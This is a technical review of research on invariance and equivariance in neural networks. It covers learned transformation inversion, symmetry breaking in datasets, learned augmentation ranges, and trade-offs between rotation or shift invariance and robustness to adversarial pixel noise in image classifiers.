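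Perspective distortions of a flat picture have an exact formula and an inverse, but it is hard to work out which distortion a particular picture has undergone. Eight numbers describe the distortion, so trying ten values of each would take 100 million runs. A score of how typical the corrected picture looks can guide the search, but such scores have many local minima, where a search that only follows the slope gets stuck.

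*Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* proposes a method, TIED, that first searches a heavily smoothed version of the score and then gradually restores the detail. It starts from a random transformation g and repeatedly updates it:

g ← g · exp(γ²sΔ + γz).

Here s is the direction in which the smoothed score improves fastest, Δ is the step size, z is random noise, and γ is a noise level that shrinks during the search. exp converts the small step into a transformation, and the dot combines it with the current one. Unlike diffusion image generators, which add and remove noise in the pixels, TIED adds noise to the transformation, so it can stretch or tilt a digit but cannot repaint it. It runs 64 searches and keeps the result with the best score.

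The researchers tested TIED on 10,000 distorted handwritten digits, using a classifier with 99.4% accuracy on undistorted ones. They tried two scores. One came from a *variational autoencoder*, a generative model trained on undistorted digits, and the other was the classifier's own confidence, which needs no extra model. Affine distortions combine shifts, rotations, stretching and shearing.

| Method | Affine distortions | Perspective distortions |
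|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 55.5% | 88.0% |
| Equivariant network | 95.1% | 95.7% |
| FoCAL, generative score | 86.4% | 89.7% |
| TIED, generative score | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| FoCAL, classifier confidence | 67.0% | 86.5% |
| TIED, classifier confidence | 82.6% | 89.8% |

TIED beat FoCAL's search with both scores, but the choice of score also made a large difference. With classifier confidence, FoCAL lowered accuracy on perspective distortions, since a classifier can assign high confidence to a digit that the search has bent into the wrong shape. Even with twice as many steps and five times as many samples per step, TIED with classifier confidence reached only 83.8% accuracy on affine distortions, far below the 97.0% with the generative score.

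With the generative score, TIED took 50 minutes for all 10,000 digits, or 0.3 seconds each, while FoCAL took 5 to 7 hours. The equivariant networks took 36 hours to train, but once trained they don't need to search for a transformation.

TIED also improved networks that solve physical equations. The heat equation describes how temperature spreads, and certain transformations of space, time and temperature turn one solution into another. A network's error was 0.011 on problems like those in its training set and 0.690 on transformed ones. Augmentation lowered the error on transformed problems to 0.081 but raised the error on familiar ones to 0.031. TIED, using the distance from the training range as its score, lowered the error on transformed problems to 0.043 without retraining the network. FoCAL's search raised that error to 1.948.

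## Data with a preferred orientation: when enforcing invariance hurts

Enforcing rotation invariance can lower accuracy when rotating an input changes the correct answer, as it may with a handwritten 6. It can also lower accuracy when rotation leaves the answer the same but makes the input unusual, as with a photograph of a cat.

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2026) names these two cases. In *functional symmetry breaking*, the correct answer does not follow the symmetry, so f*(gx) ≠ g f*(x) for some input x and transformation g, where f* is the function that gives the correct answer. In *distributional symmetry breaking*, some versions of an input are more common than others, so p(gx) ≠ p(x), where p is the probability of an input.

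*Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* describes a clear case of functional symmetry breaking. The researchers took only the 6s from MNIST, rotated each by a random angle, and labeled it "6" if it was within 90 degrees of upright and "9" otherwise. A network with built-in rotation invariance had to give a digit the same label at every angle, so its accuracy was 50%, which is chance level. Adly's networks built with the wrong symmetry group had a similar problem.

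Lawrence and colleagues instead treat real 6s and 9s as a case of distributional symmetry breaking, because networks can tell them apart accurately. On this view, a 6 is still a 6 at any angle, and its usual orientation is only a helpful clue.

### Telling original data from rotated data

It is often hard to see whether a dataset has a preferred orientation, especially if it contains molecules. Lawrence and colleagues test for one by rotating half of the examples at random and training a small network to classify examples as rotated or unchanged. The score is the network's accuracy on held-out examples. If all orientations are equally common, random rotation doesn't change the distribution of the data, so the score is about 50%.

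With only four possible rotations, the best possible score is easy to work out. Suppose every original picture is upright. The best strategy is to answer "original" for upright pictures and "rotated" for all others. It fails only when the random rotation was 0 degrees, which happens for a quarter of the rotated half, or 12.5% of all pictures. The best score is therefore 87.5%. If the originals are upright or upside down equally often, half of the rotated pictures end up in one of those two orientations, and the best score is 75%. In general, if k of r orientations occur and are equally common, the best score is

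1 − k / (2r),

which gives 50% when all four occur. For unequal shares θ₁, …, θᵣ, it is

1 − ½ Σᵢ min(1/r, θᵢ).

For example, shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 1 − ½ (0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 72.5%. For rotations in space, the best score can reach 100%, because a random rotation almost never returns an object to its original orientation.

The table shows the scores. QM9 and QM7b contain small molecules, revised MD17 contains snapshots from molecular simulations, and OC20 contains molecules on the surfaces of catalysts. The test used quarter turns for MNIST and 3D rotations for the other datasets.

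| Data | Score |
|---|---|
| OC20, surface and molecule | 99.3% |
| QM9 | 98.3% |
| Revised MD17, aspirin | 97.9% |
| OC20, molecule alone | 96.5% |
| ModelNet40 | 93.9% |
| QM7b | 89.7% |
| MNIST | 86.9% |
| Revised MD17, ethanol | 79.8% |

Many of these orientations are conventions. The software that generated the QM9 molecules can align them by default, the OC20 surfaces all lie in the same plane, and most recent work uses a pre-aligned version of ModelNet40. The test also works for other groups, such as permutations. Training a language model on crystals requires listing each crystal's atoms in some order, and a classifier could tell the original lists from shuffled ones 95% of the time. This may explain why an earlier team found that shuffling the atom order during training made its model worse at generating crystals.

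A high score does not mean that each object has only one orientation, because in three dimensions the classifier could detect two preferred orientations just as easily as one. A low score can also be misleading. Lawrence and colleagues show this with two interleaved spirals of points at different heights. An unconstrained network can separate the spirals by height alone, but a network that ignores height has to learn their winding shapes. Augmentation with random changes of height therefore lowered accuracy. The test score was still only about 50%, because the small classifier would have had to identify which spiral a point belonged to before it could detect that the point was at the wrong height.

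### Similar bias, opposite results

Lawrence and colleagues expected augmentation to lower performance on all these strongly aligned datasets. They compared four kinds of network on unrotated test data. For molecules, the table gives errors in thousandths of the standard unit, so lower is better. The dipole moment is a vector that describes how unevenly a molecule's charge is distributed.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | ModelNet40 accuracy | QM7b dipole error | QM9 dipole strength error | QM9 heat capacity error |
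|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 98.8% | 78.1% | 100 | 275 | 143 |
| Augmentation | 97.6% | 62.0% | 52 | 245 | 146 |
| Averaging over rotations | 98.0% | 61.9% | 43 | 217 | 128 |
| Equivariant architecture | 98.0% | 60.1% | 41 | 131 | 110 |

The averaging networks average their outputs over several rotated copies of each input in both training and testing. On MNIST, they use all four quarter turns, which makes them equivariant, so the two rows have the same value.

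Enforcing invariance lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 points on ModelNet40 and by about one point on MNIST. On QM7b, it roughly halved the dipole error. On QM9, the equivariant architecture and averaging improved predictions of both properties in the table, while augmentation improved predictions of one and made almost no difference to the other. These gains came despite QM9's higher score on the classifier test, so that score alone does not predict whether enforcing invariance will help.

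The drop in accuracy on ModelNet40 depends on the network. With a plain transformer, augmentation lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 76.8%, about half the drop in the table. The equivariant architecture also did not help predict every property of the QM9 molecules. For four kinds of energy, its mean error was about twice that of the network with no remedy, although the results varied widely between runs. The equivariant network differs from the others in more than its symmetry, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of invariance.

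### Whether orientation predicts the answer

One possible explanation is that orientation helps to identify a ModelNet40 object but reveals little about a molecule's properties. To test this, Lawrence and colleagues used an untrained equivariant network to assign each object an orientation, then trained a small second network to predict the object's label from that orientation alone. They repeated the test with randomly rotated objects, whose orientations carry no information about the label.

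Orientation alone gave an accuracy of 12.5% on ModelNet40, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. On QM9, orientation reduced the error by only 2% to 5% for three molecular properties. The ModelNet40 signal is also fairly weak, but it is consistent with augmentation hurting performance on that dataset.

Lawrence and colleagues showed the effect more directly with a constructed example. They rotated every QM7b molecule so that its dipole moment pointed along the vertical axis, and the network only had to predict the dipole's magnitude. The error of the network with no remedy fell from 0.100 to 0.037, slightly below the equivariant network's 0.041. This alignment is not usable in practice because it requires knowing the dipole's direction, which is part of what the network is supposed to predict.

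An equivariant architecture cannot use such a clue. Lawrence and colleagues prove that if the loss is also invariant, rotating each training example by a different angle does not change the weights the network goes through during gradient descent.

This explains why enforcing invariance can do harm, but not why it helps with molecules that already share an orientation. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that small parts of a molecule, such as a group of neighbouring atoms, occur at many angles even when whole molecules are aligned. The classifier test supports this, since the classifier scored 98.3% on whole QM9 molecules but only 65.9% on small pieces of them. But it scored even lower, 55.6%, on groups of ten neighbouring points in ModelNet40, where enforcing invariance did harm, so varied local orientations cannot be the whole explanation.

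### A regression model of the trade-off

Lawrence and colleagues analysed the problem mathematically using *ridge regression*, which predicts an answer as a weighted sum of features. It chooses the weights w that minimise

mean of (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + λ|w|²,

where the second term discourages large weights. They assume that the correct answer is β · x plus random noise of variance σ², and that β · x does not change under the group. There are n training examples and d features, of which d₀ are invariant. The results below are for a penalty λ close to zero. In this linear setting, augmentation with every transformation gives the same weights as using only the invariant features.

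With fewer features than examples, augmentation always helps, even if some orientations are much more common than others. The expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

σ²d / (n − d − 1) without augmentation and σ²d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1) with it.

For 100 examples and 50 features, of which 10 are invariant, these are 1.02σ² and 0.11σ².

Test-time averaging has no such guarantee. Suppose the answer equals an invariant feature a, the group flips the sign of another feature b, and b is almost equal to a in the data. Ordinary regression may then fit 3a − 2b, which is nearly right on that data. Averaging the outputs over both signs of b cancels the second term and leaves 3a, which is three times too large. Augmentation avoids this because training includes both signs of b, so the model learns not to use b.

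If a and b each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the expected errors are

2σ² / (n − 3) for ordinary regression and σ² / ((n − 3)(1 − ρ²)) with test-time averaging.

At a correlation of 0.99, averaging makes the error about 25 times as large. With no correlation, it halves the error.

When there are more features than examples, as in many large networks, augmentation can do harm too. An orientation-dependent feature can predict an invariant answer if it is strongly correlated with an invariant feature, and augmentation makes it unusable. Lawrence and colleagues model this with pairs of features, each consisting of an invariant feature and an orientation-dependent partner with almost the same value. All the other features vary very little. If there are fewer pairs than examples, the predictions are right on average with or without augmentation, and the error that noise causes is

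σ²α / (1 − α), where α = c + (1 − c)² / (m − c).

Here c is the number of pairs divided by n, and m is the number of usable features divided by n. One of their simulations had 100 examples, 50 pairs and 500 features, of which 200 were invariant. Without augmentation, m is 5 and the formula gives 1.25σ². Augmentation lowers m to 2, which raises the result to 2σ². Having more features helps here because the regression can spread the noise over them. Without such pairs, ordinary regression would also be wrong on average, because it would give some weight to features unrelated to the answer. Augmentation reduces that error, which can outweigh the extra noise.

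Augmentation can do harm even if all orientations are equally common. When the features are uncorrelated with equal variances, and the number of invariant features d₀ exceeds the number of examples n, noise with variance σ² contributes σ² / (d₀/n − 1) to the error. For 110 invariant features and 100 examples, this is 10σ². Chen and colleagues' guarantee for symmetric data still holds, because it applies to averaging the outputs of a trained model, not to training a new one on augmented data.

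The analysis shows how enforcing invariance can do harm. It cannot predict the size of the effect on a dataset such as ModelNet40, because ridge regression reproduces only some of the behaviour of neural networks.

### Learning how far to rotate

One response is to augment over a limited range of angles. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced Augerino, which learns the range during training. For rotations, it draws a random number ε between −1 and 1 and turns the picture by the angle θε, where θ is the learned limit. Training minimises

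mean over ε of L( f(x turned by θε), y ) − λθ².

Gradient descent can adjust θ together with the network's weights, because the angle changes smoothly with θ. The second term rewards a wide range. As long as no rotation in the range changes the label, widening the range barely affects the first term, so even a small reward is enough to widen it. Once the range is wide enough to turn a 6 into a 9, the first term rises steeply and the widening stops.

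Benton and colleagues tested this on pictures of two video game characters, each within 45 degrees of upright or upside down. The label depended on the character and on whether it was closer to upright or upside down. Augerino learned a rotation range of about 45 degrees in either direction, whether its initial range was too wide or too narrow.

Augerino was less successful on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Benton and colleagues had found that the choice of λ hardly mattered, but Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, found that it mattered a lot there. When Augerino learned how far to shift the pictures, accuracy ranged from 63.5% to 67.2% depending on λ, compared with 63.5% without augmentation and 70.1% with standard random crops, which also change the size of objects.

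Augerino also uses the same range for every input, but a range narrow enough to avoid confusing 6s with 9s is needlessly narrow for 0s. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) addresses this by learning a separate range for each class. Lawrence and colleagues instead choose rotations for each picture, using the classifier from their test. They allow a rotation only if the classifier gives the rotated picture at least a 45% probability of being an original. They tried this on three versions of a set of 1,000 training digits, with none, some or all of the digits rotated. In each case, accuracy was close to that of the better option, full augmentation or no augmentation.

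### Relaxing the constraint

Designers can also loosen the architecture. *Relaxed Rotational Equivariance via G-Biases in Vision* (2024) defines *relaxed equivariance* by allowing an error of up to ε:

‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖ ≤ ε.

Exact equivariance is the special case ε = 0.

*Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (2021) describes group convolutions that learn a separate range of rotations for each layer. If the range covers the full circle, the layer is equivariant to all rotations, up to sampling error. If the range shrinks to zero, the layer becomes an ordinary convolution. Learning the range raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on the task with rotated 6s.

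The gains on photographs were smaller. With eight sampled rotations, learning the ranges raised accuracy from 86.1% to 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.6% to 57.3% on CIFAR-100. An ordinary network with Augerino reached 82.4% and 53.0% on the same two datasets. On rotated MNIST, where full invariance is appropriate, learning the ranges made almost no difference.

Other methods control the error more directly. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) relaxes each equivariance constraint by an amount learned during training. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) trains an unconstrained model with an added penalty for breaking equivariance. The resulting networks matched or beat equivariant ones and ran up to ten times faster.

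### Giving the network the orientation

An equivariant network can also use orientation if it receives it as a separate input. Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, tested this with a *reference frame* R, a set of arrows that mark directions such as the object's top and front. The frame turns with the object, and for an invariant output the network satisfies

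f(gx, gR) = f(x, R).

It can therefore distinguish the top of a table from its underside, however someone has turned the table.

Vadgama and colleagues tested the networks on labeling the parts of objects in ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models. The table gives the average overlap between predicted and true parts. The third network receives each point's coordinates as plain numbers rather than as directions that rotate with the object.

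| Network | Aligned objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| Equivariant, with reference frame | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Equivariant layers, with plain coordinates | 85.3% | 36.7% |
| No built-in rotation symmetry | 85.2% | 31.6% |

On aligned objects, the reference frame and the plain coordinates each improved the overlap by about one point. On rotated objects, only the network with the reference frame kept this gain. However, the frame has to turn with the object, so this method requires the object's true orientation. A robot might get the vertical direction from a sensor, but a 3D file from an unknown source may contain no such information.

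### When orientations change in use

Researchers usually split one collection into training and test data, so both have the same preferred orientation. A network that relies on this orientation scores well on the test data but may fail on objects from another source, such as a program that saves 3D models with a different axis pointing up.

Lawrence and colleagues measured this by randomly rotating the ModelNet40 test objects. The accuracy of the network with no remedy fell from 78.1% to 16.9%, much as PointNet's had in the earlier tests. The augmented network scored 62.0% on aligned objects and 62.4% on rotated ones. Augmentation therefore lowers accuracy by 16 points when all objects are aligned, but raises it by 45 points when all are randomly rotated.

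These figures imply that, for a mixture of the two, augmentation gives higher overall accuracy when more than about 26% of objects are at random angles. The threshold is about 10% for the plain transformer, which lost less accuracy from augmentation and did worse on rotated objects without it.

Lawrence and colleagues advise caution about enforcing invariance only when three conditions all hold: the data have a preferred orientation, that orientation helps to predict the answer, and the network will not have to handle other orientations. Their classifier test can help to check the first condition, and their orientation-only prediction can help to check the second, though they have not established how strongly orientation must predict the answer before enforcing invariance does harm. The third condition depends on where the network will be used, which cannot be determined from the training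 data.

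## Invariance and pixel noise: when one kind of robustness costs another

Someone who knows how a classifier works can add a faint pattern to a photograph that people don't notice but that changes the predicted label. Researchers usually limit such a pattern by the largest change it makes to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a network f is robust to *pixel noise* of size ε on an image x when

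f(x + δ) = f(x) for every pattern δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

A common limit for colour photographs is 8/255, or eight brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The noise in these tests comes from a program that follows the gradient of the loss to find a harmful pattern, so it is not random. *Noise accuracy* is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly with this noise added. The search can miss harmful patterns, so the measured noise accuracy may be too high.

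Small shifts can be large changes by this measure. Moving a white stroke on a black background by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1, far above a noise limit of 0.3. A network can therefore resist noise within that limit and still fail when the stroke moves.

### Networks trained against noise

Engstrom and colleagues' tests of small rotations and shifts included networks trained on the most harmful noise patterns. The last three columns of the table give worst-case accuracy over the same grid of angles and shifts as before, over its shifts alone, and over its rotations alone.

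| Images | Training | Clean | Both | Shifts only | Rotations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.31% | 26.02% | 89.80% | 70.98% |
| MNIST | Against noise | 98.65% | 1.20% | 34.13% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62% | 2.80% | 66.17% | 24.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against noise | 80.21% | 6.02% | 59.02% | 20.98% |

Noise training made the digit classifier much more fragile, mainly to shifts. On CIFAR-10, it raised worst-case accuracy on the full grid by three points but lowered it for shifts alone and for rotations alone. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent. When they added noise to rotated and shifted images, the total loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

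### A white dot and a black dot

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which shift invariance makes a network less robust to adversarial pixel noise, so the two kinds of robustness are not always independent. The example has two classes with one picture each, a white dot on grey and a black dot on grey.

Let the picture have d pixels, with grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "white" if the total is positive. If the squared weights add up to 1, the absolute value of the total is the picture's distance from the decision boundary, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes needed to reach it.

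If the dot always appears at the same pixel, the classifier can give that pixel a weight of 1 and ignore the rest. The totals are then 1 and −1. Reaching the boundary takes a change of length 1, which turns the dot grey and leaves an empty picture.

A shift-invariant classifier has to answer "white" wherever the white dot is. With the dot at pixel i, the total is the weight wᵢ, so every weight must be positive, and the smallest one determines how close the nearest picture is to the boundary. Since the squares add up to 1, the smallest weight is at most

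1 / √d,

which requires all the weights to be equal. The best shift-invariant classifier therefore uses only the sum of the pixels. For a picture 28 pixels wide, d is 784 and the distance is 1/28, compared with 1 for the position-dependent classifier. Subtracting 1/784 from every pixel is a change of exactly this length and brings the sum to zero. Subtracting slightly more makes the classifier answer "black", although the white dot is still plainly visible.

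Singla and colleagues prove that infinitely wide two-layer networks have the same boundaries in this example. A *fully connected* network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, behaves like the position-dependent classifier, and a convolutional network with global average pooling behaves like the shift-invariant one. Real networks came close to these predictions, with the fully connected one needing a change of nearly 1 and the convolutional one about 1/√d.

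### Shift invariance on real images

In the best-controlled test on real images, Singla and colleagues trained networks with one convolutional layer on MNIST. The filters were as wide as the image, so without padding they fit in only one position and the network is fully connected. Wrap-around padding lets them slide to other positions. As the padding increased from 0 to 28 pixels, consistency under random shifts rose from 18% to 98%, and the more consistent networks were less robust to noise.

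Their comparisons of larger networks point the same way. On ImageNet, AlexNet was more robust to noise than the other convolutional networks but less consistent, at 78% compared with over 85% for the rest. This evidence is weaker because AlexNet is an older design that also differs from the others in many other ways.

Shift invariance does not always reduce robustness. Singla and colleagues also trained networks on artificial signals of 2,000 numbers, with 50 signals in each class. When the signals were random patterns, the average change needed to fool the network was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a convolutional one. When the signals were waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other, the convolutional network was harder to fool, with an average change of 0.272 compared with 0.129 for the fully connected one.

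Every shift of a wave is a combination of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, so including all the shifts adds few new directions to the data. The shifts of a random pattern point in up to 2,000 directions. Singla and colleagues suggest that these extra directions bring the classes closer together. The waves also show a limit of the dot argument. Each wave sums to zero, so a shift-invariant linear classifier could not separate the classes, but a convolutional network can use more than the sum.

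### Rotation augmentation against noise training

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary and group-convolutional networks on progressively wider ranges of rotation. In both kinds of network, wider ranges made predictions more stable under rotation but less stable under noise. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network trained on the full range of rotations lost more than half of its stability at a noise size of only 2/255. The paper's supplement reports a similar result for ordinary networks on MNIST, where accuracy at a noise size of 0.3 fell from about 65% without rotations in training to 20% with the full range.

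The next table shows the results of combining rotation augmentation with noise training on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy is for random rotations over the full circle, and the noise size is 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Average, rotated | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.89% | 33.99% | 0.05% |
| Rotation augmentation | 85.00% | 83.78% | 0.00% |
| Noise training | 80.08% | 33.07% | 44.88% |
| Noise training, then rotation augmentation | 85.46% | 83.99% | 0.00% |
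| Rotation augmentation, then noise training | 81.03% | 33.19% | 45.80% |
| Both together | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% |
| Both together, gradually harder | 64.96% | 61.41% | 36.01% |

Training for one kind of robustness and then the other erased the gain from the first. Training for both at once kept some of each, but clean accuracy fell to 54.60%. Kamath and colleagues recovered about ten points by starting with weaker noise and a narrower range of angles, then increasing both during training. Accuracy under noise was still almost nine points lower than with noise training alone.

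The drop in accuracy depends on the network. With an 18-layer ResNet instead of the VGG network in the table, training for both kinds of robustness at once gave 65.30% clean accuracy and 38.00% noise accuracy. Part of the drop may come from the rotations themselves, since augmentation over the full circle lowered clean accuracy by eight points even without noise training.

The evidence that noise training harms rotation robustness is weaker. Kamath and colleagues found that models trained against larger noise changed their predictions more often under rotation. But in the table, noise training lowered accuracy on rotated images by less than a percentage point, which agrees better with Engstrom and colleagues' view that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

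*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) also tested training against both kinds of change. Alternating between the two kinds gave the best balance, but in most settings even the best method did not match networks trained for one kind alone.

### What the trade-off theorem covers

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in a simplified model of the data. Each input has one feature that matches the correct label with probability p, and the noise is too small to reverse it. It also has many weak features that are reliable only in combination. The transformation shifts the weak features in a cycle, and the noise is just large enough to reverse the link between each of them and the label. If R is a classifier's accuracy on randomly transformed inputs, then

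noise accuracy ≤ 1 − R(1 − p)/p.

Noise accuracy is at most 40% when p = 0.6 and R = 90%, but the limit rises to about 95% when p = 0.95. The trade-off is therefore severe only when the feature that survives noise is unreliable.

The supplement derives the theorem's limit with clean accuracy in place of R. In this model, any accurate classifier therefore faces the limit, whether or not it tolerates the transformation, so the theorem does not single out invariance as the cause. Kamath and colleagues reply that accuracy on the original inputs does not guarantee accuracy on transformed ones. They prove that a classifier can be at least 97% accurate on the original inputs and at most 85% accurate on transformed ones.

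### Invariance to changes that matter

High accuracy on noisy images can be a fault if the noise limit allows changes that alter the correct answer. At a limit of 0.4, a white stroke can darken to 0.6 while the black background brightens to 0.4, which leaves little of the original digit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this fault *excessive invariance* in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A network with this fault gives the changed image the same label as before, although a person would now label it differently.

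To find such cases, their program took an MNIST digit and looked for a similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts of the second digit. It then made the first digit more like the second, within the noise limit. Forty people labelled the results. At a limit of 0.4, the program changed people's answer for 37 of 100 digits. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand and changed people's answer for 88% of them.

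They then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under any noise up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that noise within the limit never changes the right answer.

The five other noise-resistant networks in the comparison had the same fault. At a limit of 0.4, they agreed with people on 8% to 27% of the program's images that had changed people's answer, while an ordinary network agreed on 51%. These percentages come from only a few dozen images, but training against larger noise also made the fault steadily worse.

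Augmentation with small rotations and shifts reduced excessive invariance. Networks trained with both these transformations and noise agreed with people more often, but those trained against large noise still did worse than an ordinary network. Tramèr and colleagues explain that noise-resistant networks can rely on accidental regularities of a dataset. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and remains useful under large noise. Training on harmless variations can make a network less likely to use such clues.

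### Equivariant branches that resist noise

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report that equivariant layers improve robustness to noise, even without training on noise. In their main design, the first layer of a small convolutional network has parallel branches. One is an ordinary convolution, another applies filters at four orientations, and a third processes the picture at several sizes. Ordinary layers then process the combined results. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with noise found by a multi-step gradient search.

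| Branches in the first layer | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 2.49% | below 1% |
| Ordinary and scale | 21.34% | 1.38% |
| Ordinary and rotation | 24.72% | 3.81% |
| All three | 29.62% | 6.04% |

They also built a 10-layer network in which every convolution was equivariant to quarter turns. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on noisy images was 64.96% at a noise level of 0.01 and 52.37% at 0.03, compared with 67.0% and 54.0% for an ordinary network trained with noise.

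The advantage did not hold in all their tests. On CIFAR-10 images with added fog, blur and other damage, mean accuracy at a noise size of 0.01 was 7.28% for the ordinary network and 13.59% with a rotation branch, but only 2.95% with all three branches.

The theory does not explain the gains well. Wang and colleagues prove that an equivariant network is equally sensitive to noise at every rotated copy of an image, but that sensitivity can still be high. The shift-invariant dot classifier, for example, is the same small distance from the boundary wherever the dot is. Wang and colleagues also argue that equivariance limits how the gradient varies along an image's orbit. Under quarter turns, however, an orbit contains only four separate pictures, and a small change to one cannot turn it into another.

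### Whether the results conflict

The findings do not directly contradict each other, because the experiments varied different things. Kamath and colleagues widened the range of rotations in training and compared networks of the same design. Wang and colleagues changed the layers and did not test whether their networks tolerated rotation better. A network with equivariant branches only in its first layer need not be invariant, because ordinary layers follow it. Resizing the picture may also smooth away some of the noise, which would help even without any built-in symmetry.

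The result for the fully equivariant network is harder to reconcile with the other results. They could all still be right if equivariant layers raise accuracy on noisy images and wider rotation augmentation lowers it again.

Attack strength is a larger uncertainty, because a weak gradient search makes a fragile network look robust. Kamath and colleagues checked for this by increasing the search from 10 steps to 100, and a noise-trained network's accuracy under noise fell only from 45.05% to 43.26%. Wang and colleagues do not report the number or size of their steps. Their network's 52.37% accuracy at a noise size of 0.03 is also surprisingly high without noise training, since Kamath and colleagues' standard network scored 0.05% at almost the same noise size.

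Robustness to rotation attacks is better established for equivariant networks. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) found that on MNIST, every rotation-equivariant network it tested was less sensitive to the angle of rotation than an ordinary one. Rotation is the transformation built into these networks' layers, so the result does not predict how they would respond to pixel noise.
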